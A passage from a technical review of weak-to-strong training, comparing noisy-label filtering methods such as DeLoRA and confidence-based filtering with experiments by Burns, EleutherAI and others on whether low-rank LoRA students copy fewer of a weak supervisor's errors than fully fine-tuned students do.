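| TREC | 40%, random | 90.2% | 90.5% | 97.6% |
| SST-2 | 40%, random | 64.6% | 66.8% | 95.8% |
| SST-2 | 40%, small network's errors | 63.2% | 66.5% | 95.0% |
| SST-5 | 40%, small network's errors | 46.8% | 46.6% | 55.0% |
| Hausa | 50%, already present | 49.8% | 51.7% | 60.1% |
| Yorùbá | 33%, already present | 67.0% | 70.1% | 78.6% |
| AlleNoise | 15%, already present | 65.8% | 67.7% | 76.3% |

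DeLoRA comes close to the accuracy of training on correct labels, which gave 98.6 percent on TREC and 97.0 percent on SST-2. But much of the gain may come from GPT-4o, which scored 91.5 percent on SST-2 without any training on the task. On TREC with 40 percent random errors, leaving out the direct training of the detector, including GPT-4o's checks, reduced accuracy from 97.6 to 92.0 percent, less than two points above plain LoRA. Discarding the rejected examples instead of having GPT-4o relabel them gave 94.3 percent. Yuan and colleagues also used correctly labelled data to choose their settings. In weak-to-strong training, filling GPT-4o's role would require a better labeller than the weak supervisor, and anyone who had one could use it as the supervisor.

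Adding a second adapter does not help without the timed penalties. With two adapters and no penalties, accuracy on TREC was 77.8 percent, far below the 90.2 percent with a single adapter. Steele also ran DeLoRA on AG News with a much smaller model and random errors in 30 percent of the labels. It scored 90.3 percent, below the 91.5 percent from plain training, though Steele did little tuning.

Yuan and colleagues report that DeLoRA identifies correct labels much better than selecting low-loss examples does, but their low-loss baseline was no better than chance. On SST-2 with 40 percent random errors, 59.8 percent of the labels the baseline accepted were correct, compared with 60 percent of all labels in the dataset. DeLoRA reached 99.95 percent, but a low-loss method that worked properly might have come much closer to that.

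### What if the errors follow a rule?

All three methods treat a label as suspect when it is hard to learn, so they can miss a systematic error that is easy to learn. The grader who marks every fluent answer as correct makes this kind of error. Both of RACT's adapters would learn the grader's rule, so their losses on the fluent but false answers would be about equal and RACT would keep the labels. In clean routing, those labels would have a low loss and would go through the adapter in most layers. DeLoRA's clean adapter would probably learn the rule early, along with the truth, unless GPT-4o's checks prevented it.

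The methods could also reject correct labels on hard or unusual questions. A student may be able to fit such a label only by memorizing it, which makes the label look like a random error. Suppose 200 of the grader's 1,000 labels are wrong because of the fluency rule, and RACT flags 50 hard questions with correct labels. Removing them leaves 200 wrong labels out of 950, so the error rate rises from 20 to 21 percent. The student also loses examples that could have taught it something new.

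Filtering could still help with a supervisor that makes both kinds of mistake. If 100 of the 200 errors were random slips and RACT removed exactly those, the error rate would fall to 11 percent. But all the remaining errors would follow the rule, and the student would have fewer labels that contradict it.

Steele tested only symmetric noise and leaves other kinds to future work. DeLoRA's test on the small network's errors is the closest any of the three methods comes to a test on a weak model's mistakes. DeLoRA was slightly less reliable on these errors than on random ones. With 40 percent of the SST-2 labels wrong, 96.4 percent of the labels it accepted were correct, compared with 99.95 percent for random errors. Because GPT-4o was also involved, we can't tell how well the two adapters would have done alone.

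### Labels written by language models

Experiments with full fine-tuning suggest that a language model's errors are much harder to detect than random ones. In *NoiseBench*, Merdjanovska, Aynetdinov and Akbik (2024) trained the same model to find names of people, places and organizations in news articles, using labels from several imperfect sources, including experts, crowd workers and GPT-3.5. For comparison, they created artificial errors at about the same rates.

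Merdjanovska and colleagues trained a model to find names using GPT-3.5's labels, which had an error rate of about 46 percent. The model reached an F1 of 62.6 percent, while one trained on labels with a similar rate of uniformly random errors reached 89.7 percent. When the artificial errors mimicked how often GPT-3.5 confused each pair of classes, the score was 68.6 percent. So most of the gap between the first two scores came from which classes GPT-3.5 confused, and some came from which particular words it got wrong.

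They also tracked which labels the model learned first over 100 passes through the data. With artificial errors, the model at first matched the correct labels better than the noisy ones it was training on, and memorized the errors later. With real errors, including GPT-3.5's, it matched the noisy labels better from the start. Clean routing and DeLoRA both rely on the model learning correct labels first, so they would help little with real errors. Stopping training at the best possible moment raised the score on GPT-3.5's labels by only 1 point. Training on just the sentences with entirely correct labels raised it by 13 points, but none of the six methods they tested for handling wrong labels raised it by more than 3.

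In *Calibrating Pre-trained Language Classifiers on LLM-generated Noisy Labels via Iterative Refinement*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found a similar contrast when they trained BERT to classify the relationship between two things mentioned in a sentence. They tested two methods that train a pair of networks and select low-loss examples. When half the labels were randomly wrong, these methods raised accuracy by 5.2 and 8.4 points. On labels that Llama-3-70B wrote without seeing any examples, they raised it by 0.9 and 1.7 points. Across labels from five language models and two ways of prompting them, the change in accuracy ranged from a loss of 1.2 points to a gain of 4.2.

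Artificial instance-dependent noise was a poor substitute for a language model's errors, since the same two methods gained 7.3 and 11.2 points with the artificial noise. Kim and colleagues' results with that kind of noise may therefore overstate how useful clean routing would be with a real supervisor.

Some of a language model's errors are detectable, however. Ye and colleagues trained a second model to infer a text's correct label from the labels of similar texts, which raised the accuracy of Llama-3-70B's labels from 51.6 to 64.3 percent. This could fail if a supervisor's rule causes errors across whole groups of similar texts, because the neighbours of a wrongly labelled text would then have the same error. The labellers in both studies were larger than the models learning from them, the reverse of weak-to-strong training. A strong student might find a weak supervisor's errors easier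 to recognize.

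## What have weak-to-strong experiments with low-rank students found?

Low-rank students usually beat their weak supervisors, but so do fully fine-tuned students, and no experiment has shown that low rank helps. There seems to be no published comparison of LoRA and full fine-tuning on weak labels with learning rates tuned for each. Burns and colleagues come closest, remarking briefly that they tried LoRA at several ranks and saw no improvement.

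### How fully fine-tuned students overfit

Burns and colleagues fine-tuned models from the GPT-4 family whose pretraining compute spanned seven orders of magnitude. They used 22 sets of yes-or-no language questions, chess puzzles, and human preferences between chatbot answers, which OpenAI had collected to train ChatGPT.

Students beat their supervisors in nearly every setting, but by very different amounts. On the language tasks, PGR was above 0.2 even with very weak supervisors and often above 0.5 for the largest students. On chess, PGR was close to zero with the smallest supervisors but could exceed 0.4 when supervisor and student were close in size. On the preference data, PGR was usually about 0.1.

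Students much larger than their supervisors also overfitted. On the preference data, their accuracy often rose at first and then fell well before the end of the first pass. The students had not yet seen any example twice, so they were probably learning to predict the supervisor in general rather than memorizing individual labels. An adapter too small to memorize individual labels would not prevent this, although one that learned more slowly might delay it.

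Burns and colleagues used true labels to find the best point to stop training, to see how much accuracy the students lost. Stopping at that point raised PGR by about 0.05 on the preference data. On the language tasks, it raised PGR by 0.15 compared with the end of training, and by 0.10 compared with stopping on held-out weak labels. These gains may be slightly overestimated, because the best of many noisy measurements is partly luck. Still, stopping on weak labels evidently left much of the overfitting, as we would expect if many of the errors were systematic. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) also concludes, from bounds on the student's error, that the student should avoid excessive training on weak labels.

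Agreement on test questions is further evidence of copying. In many cases, a student gave the same answer as its supervisor on noticeably more questions than the supervisor got right, so the student must have shared some of the supervisor's errors.

Larger students agreed with their supervisors' errors less often. This held on all three kinds of task, and without early stopping. Part of the trend may be due to larger models making fewer mistakes of their own, but it still fits poorly with the capacity claim.

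### Restricting the student in other ways

Burns and colleagues tested several ways to keep students from imitating weak labels, including LoRA, stronger weight decay and dropout, and found no significant improvement. They report no accuracies, ranks or learning rates for the LoRA students, and say they did not tune every method optimally. If they used a learning rate suited to full fine-tuning, the adapters may have trained too slowly for a fair test. The result is therefore evidence against a large, easily obtained benefit from LoRA, but they could have missed a modest one. They add that regularization might matter more for students that can fit weak labels well, which theirs had trouble doing.

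Some of their other students were more restricted than any LoRA student. In one set of experiments, they froze the whole pretrained network and trained only a new output layer. The results followed the same pattern as full fine-tuning, but accuracy was lower. In another, AlexNet, an old image classifier with 56.6 percent accuracy, labelled photographs for two frozen networks that had learned from images without labels:

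| Frozen student | Trained on weak labels | Trained on true labels | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 60.7% | 63.7% | 0.58 |
| ViT-B/8 | 64.2% | 74.9% | 0.42 |

Both students kept their pretrained features fixed during training, yet both remained well below their ceilings. Fixing the features therefore does not by itself prevent weak labels from doing harm, because an output layer can combine good features in the wrong way.

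The weights of the most restricted students were not changed. Burns and colleagues put five questions with weak labels in the prompt and asked the model to answer a new one. Small students did badly, but the largest matched or beat students given ordinary fine-tuning on weak labels. So a large model may need very little change to bring out its existing knowledge. However, these tasks may resemble material in the models' pretraining data, and the researchers think this resemblance helps prompting more than fine-tuning. Five labels also give a student much less evidence of the supervisor's tendencies than thousands do.

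A restriction on the student's answers worked much better than LoRA did. Burns and colleagues call it an auxiliary confidence loss. It replaces the weak label in training with a mixture:

target = (1 − α) × weak label + α × student's own answer

The weak label is the supervisor's probability for "yes". The student's own answer counts as 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", with the cut-off set so that half the answers in each batch count as "yes". If α is 0.5, the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 and the student's own answer is "no", the target is the average of 0.7 and 0, which is 0.35. The student can match this target exactly and still answer "no".

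With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. It also made the student agree less with the supervisor, mainly where the supervisor was wrong. For smaller students, it did slightly worse than ordinary training. The loss resembles the anchor claim, but it pulls the student toward its own current answers and doesn't restrict its weights. Its success shows that these tasks left a lot of room for improvement, at least for the largest students.

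### A student with a rank-8 adapter

EleutherAI trained Llama 3 8B on labels from a much smaller model, Qwen1.5 0.5B. The supervisor, the student and the ceiling model all used LoRA at rank 8. Training lasted up to three passes over the data, and the researchers stopped each student early based on how well it predicted held-out weak labels. They scored each model on how well it ranked true items above false ones, as in the "quirky" model experiments.

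PGR was above zero on all 21 datasets where the models' scores left room for a difference. This is good evidence that a low-rank student can improve on its supervisor, but not that low rank caused the improvement, because the experiment had no fully fine-tuned student and used only one rank. Fully fine-tuned students had already achieved positive PGRs on similar tasks. The default training also included early stopping and the confidence loss (α = 0.5), either of which could have limited imitation.

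EleutherAI tried several further changes, most of which aimed to make the student rely more on what it had already learned. In one, the trained student relabelled its own training data, and a fresh copy of the model trained on the new labels. Even if the copy imitated these labels perfectly, it would do no worse than the first student. Two rounds of relabelling did not consistently improve performance.

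Changing the loss also had little effect. The confidence loss beat ordinary cross-entropy on 16 of the 21 datasets, but two tests on the size of the differences gave p-values of 0.135 and 0.079. EleutherAI note that a large effect would be surprising at these model sizes, since the original gains came mainly from much larger gaps between supervisor and student. Two other losses, one that penalized uncertain predictions and one that trained only on examples where the student was unsure, were not convincingly better than cross-entropy.

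The researchers also used the weak labels to train simple classifiers on the pretrained student's activations. They tried using these classifiers to answer the test questions, to remove the weak labels that differed most from the classifiers' predictions, and to relabel the training set. All three methods did poorly compared with ordinary weak-to-strong training, although they helped on a few datasets.

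One of the classifiers gave each question the average label of its 50 nearest neighbours, the training questions with the most similar activations. Averaging over more neighbours makes the classifier rely more on whatever is prominent in the student's features, and on most datasets it steadily reduced accuracy. A nearest-neighbour classifier is very different from a low-rank adapter, but this result does not support the idea that a tighter anchor would help on these tasks.

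EleutherAI suggest that ordinary training may already bring out nearly everything the student knows about these tasks. If so, changing the rank should also make little difference. They caution that their negative results may not hold for larger models.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) used the same general setup, with 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks, to test whether the similarity between supervisor and student before training predicts how much the student gains. It studied which models to pair, so it did not measure how much LoRA contributes.

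### Removing doubtful answers

In *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) changed the student's training data and let training update all of its weights. Their supervisors were small chat models that wrote worked solutions to mathematics problems. The students were much larger base models, trained for two passes on problems from GSM8K (school-level word problems) and MATH (a harder set).

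The method has two stages. In the first, the supervisor answers each problem ten times. If its most common answer comes up often enough, the problem stays in the training set with that answer, and the student trains on this set. In the second, the student answers the discarded problems itself, and the researchers again keep only the consistent answers. They then train a fresh copy of the student on both sets.

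| Student and test | No filtering | First stage | Both stages | PGR, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, GSM8K | 75.2% | 80.3% | 81.5% | 0.07 / 1.21 |
| Llama 3 70B, MATH | 27.2% | 34.4% | 35.2% | 0.36 / 1.21 |
| DeepSeek 67B, GSM8K | 62.4% | 71.1% | 72.9% | 0.51 / 0.90 |
| DeepSeek 67B, MATH | 16.8% | 21.2% | 21.8% | 0.66 / 1.27 |

The paper gives 18.2 percent for the unfiltered Llama student on MATH, but that figure doesn't match the performance gap recovered (PGR) it reports. The table uses 27.2 percent, which does match.

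The gains in accuracy are substantial, but some of the PGRs exaggerate them. On GSM8K, the reported PGRs imply that the Llama supervisor scored about 74.8 percent and the ceiling about 80.4. Because that gap is small, a 6.3-point rise in the student's accuracy moved PGR from almost 0 to well above 1. A PGR above 1 also means that the student did better than one trained on the correct reference solutions. Removing wrong answers can't explain that by itself. Perhaps the chat models' solutions were easier to learn from than the reference solutions.

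Shi and colleagues attribute the unfiltered students' poor results to overfitting on wrong answers, but their evidence is indirect and consists mainly of the improvement from filtering. They also found that filtering too strictly does harm. On MATH, which rates problems from 1 to 5 in difficulty, stricter filtering lowered the average level of the remaining problems from 3.48 to 2.66, because the supervisor was seldom consistent on hard problems. The second stage restores some of the hard problems. Its filter also matters, because on GSM8K, adding every answer the student gave to the discarded problems did not improve accuracy at any of the four thresholds tested and usually lowered it.

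Filtering by confidence was less useful to Burns and colleagues, who kept only the 5 to 20 percent of labels in each class on which the supervisor was most confident. This helped when the labels were about 60 percent accurate, but not once accuracy reached 70 to 80 percent. The type of question may explain some of the difference. A supervisor that guesses at a mathematics problem will rarely give the same wrong number many times, whereas all its wrong answers to a yes-or-no question are the same.

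Consistency also doesn't protect against a supervisor that follows a faulty rule, because the supervisor would give the same wrong answer all ten times. For less systematic errors, though, Shi and colleagues show that better data can help a fully fine-tuned student a great deal. They trained no LoRA students, so we can't say whether a low rank would have produced some of the same improvement or added to it.

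### Adding correct labels

Two other studies trained LoRA students with limited supervision, but used correct labels for some or all of the training. In *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, Mallen and Belrose (2024) studied how to divide a budget between cheap weak labels and expensive correct ones. They used the same student as EleutherAI and, in most experiments, the same supervisor. They trained the student first on weak labels and then on correct ones.

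They priced a correct label at $1 and a weak label at 10 cents. Averaged over three datasets, the best results for each budget were:

| Budget | Best accuracy | Share of labels that were weak |
|---|---|---|
| $65 | 70% | All |
| $257 | 77% | 90% |
| $1,025 | 82% | 30% |
| $4,097 | 87% | None |

When the labeling budget was small, weak labels were the better purchase because they moved the student in roughly the right direction. Once the student had learned nearly all it could from them, more weak labels added little and correct labels became worth buying. This suggests that a second training stage with some correct labels is a practical remedy for a weak supervisor's errors, if someone can supply those labels.

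Mallen and Belrose also put two weakly labeled examples before every question, during training and testing. At the $65 budget, this raised accuracy from 70 to 75 percent, possibly because it made the task more salient to the student. The confidence loss did not improve on ordinary training at any budget in the table. Mallen and Belrose did not compare LoRA with full fine-tuning, and they acknowledge that full fine-tuning could change some of their results.

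Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, trained models on easy questions with correct labels rather than weak ones, then tested them on hard questions. This is relevant to weak supervision because a supervisor may be reliable on easy questions even if it can't answer hard ones. Their LoRA students were versions of Llama 2 with 70 billion weights, stored at reduced precision to save memory and trained at rank 16 on 160 examples.

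Hase and colleagues found that LoRA students trained on easy questions improved on hard questions 70 to 100 percent as much as students trained on hard ones, on every dataset except one of mathematics word problems. They tested four datasets and got similar results with prompting, so the effect does not depend on LoRA. With training questions of all difficulties, LoRA and a linear classifier on frozen activations both scored 89.5 percent on school science questions, while prompting with ten examples scored 91.8 percent.

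They tested wrong labels only with the linear classifier. When they mislabeled hard questions twice as often as easy ones, easy questions became the better training data once 10 percent of the easy questions were mislabeled. But easy data is not always enough. The chess models that Burns and colleagues trained on easy puzzles did no better on the hardest puzzles than before fine-tuning.

### What else differs between the experiments

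Comparing LoRA results from one study with full fine-tuning results from another would not isolate the effect of rank, because many other settings differ too:

| Study | Update and rank | Adapted layers | Passes | Learning rate | Stopping rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burns and colleagues, language tasks | Full fine-tuning | All | 2 | Not reported | Accuracy on held-out weak labels |
| Burns and colleagues, chess | Full fine-tuning | All | 5 | Not reported | None |
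| Burns and colleagues, preferences | Full fine-tuning | All | 1 | Not reported | None |
| Burns and colleagues, LoRA trial | LoRA, several ranks | Each layer | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| EleutherAI | LoRA, rank 8 | Not reported | Up to 3 | 0.00008 | Ranking score on held-out weak labels |
| Shi and colleagues | Full fine-tuning | All | 2 | 0.00001 | None reported |
| Mallen and Belrose, main experiments | LoRA, rank not reported | Not reported | Up to 625 steps per stage | 0.00008 | Ranking score on held-out labels of the same quality |
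| Hase and colleagues, correct labels | LoRA, rank 16 | Software defaults | 3 (about 12 steps) | 0.0001 | Fixed length |

The learning rates for LoRA are 8 to 10 times the one rate reported for full fine-tuning, close to the ratio Thinking Machines recommends. But the models, tasks and types of answer also differ. The missing information about which layers were adapted matters too, because a student whose attention-only adapter learns slowly could copy fewer errors in a short run, whatever the adapter's rank.

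### What a fair comparison would need

A direct test would train the same student on the same weak labels with full fine-tuning and with LoRA at several ranks, adapting the same layers each time. It would also tune the learning rate separately for each method and rank, since LoRA is more sensitive to learning rate than full fine-tuning is, according to *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*.

Tuning is harder with weak labels than with correct ones. If researchers choose the learning rate at which the student best predicts held-out weak labels, they may favour the one that makes it copy the supervisor most closely. Mallen and Belrose instead tuned the learning rate on true labels from two datasets. Reporting results from both ways of tuning would be useful, since a LoRA advantage that appeared only after tuning on true labels would be hard to obtain in practice.

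All the students should also be measured against the same ceiling, because a low rank could raise PGR just by lowering the ceiling. In *A Fine-Grained Analysis of the LoRA Fine-Tuning Landscape* (2026), test accuracy on MNLI, the sentence-inference task, rose steadily from 60.4 percent at rank 1 to 66.9 percent at rank 512. Suppose a supervisor scores 55 percent on this task and a student trained on its labels scores 60. The student's PGR is 0.93 with the rank-1 ceiling and 0.42 with the rank-512 ceiling.

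Any effect of rank could easily be small. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* cites a comparison on more than 100 tasks, presumably with ordinary labels, in which LoRA averaged about 2 points below full fine-tuning. *Learning Rate Matters* (2026) compares LoRA with several of its variants across a range of ranks. It finds gaps of at most 1.67 points on mathematics and 2.15 on code, and the order of the methods changes from rank to rank. EleutherAI could not establish a benefit from the confidence loss, even though the loss improved results on 16 of 21 datasets. A study of rank would probably need repeated runs on at least 21 datasets.

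Finally, the researchers should measure accuracy on true labels throughout training, without using it to decide when to stop. With randomly corrupted labels, LoRA mostly slowed the decline in accuracy after the peak and did little to raise the peak. If the same happened with weak labels, LoRA would mainly help people who cannot tell when to stop training. A higher peak would be much better evidence than a slower decline that a low-rank student had learned more of the truth.
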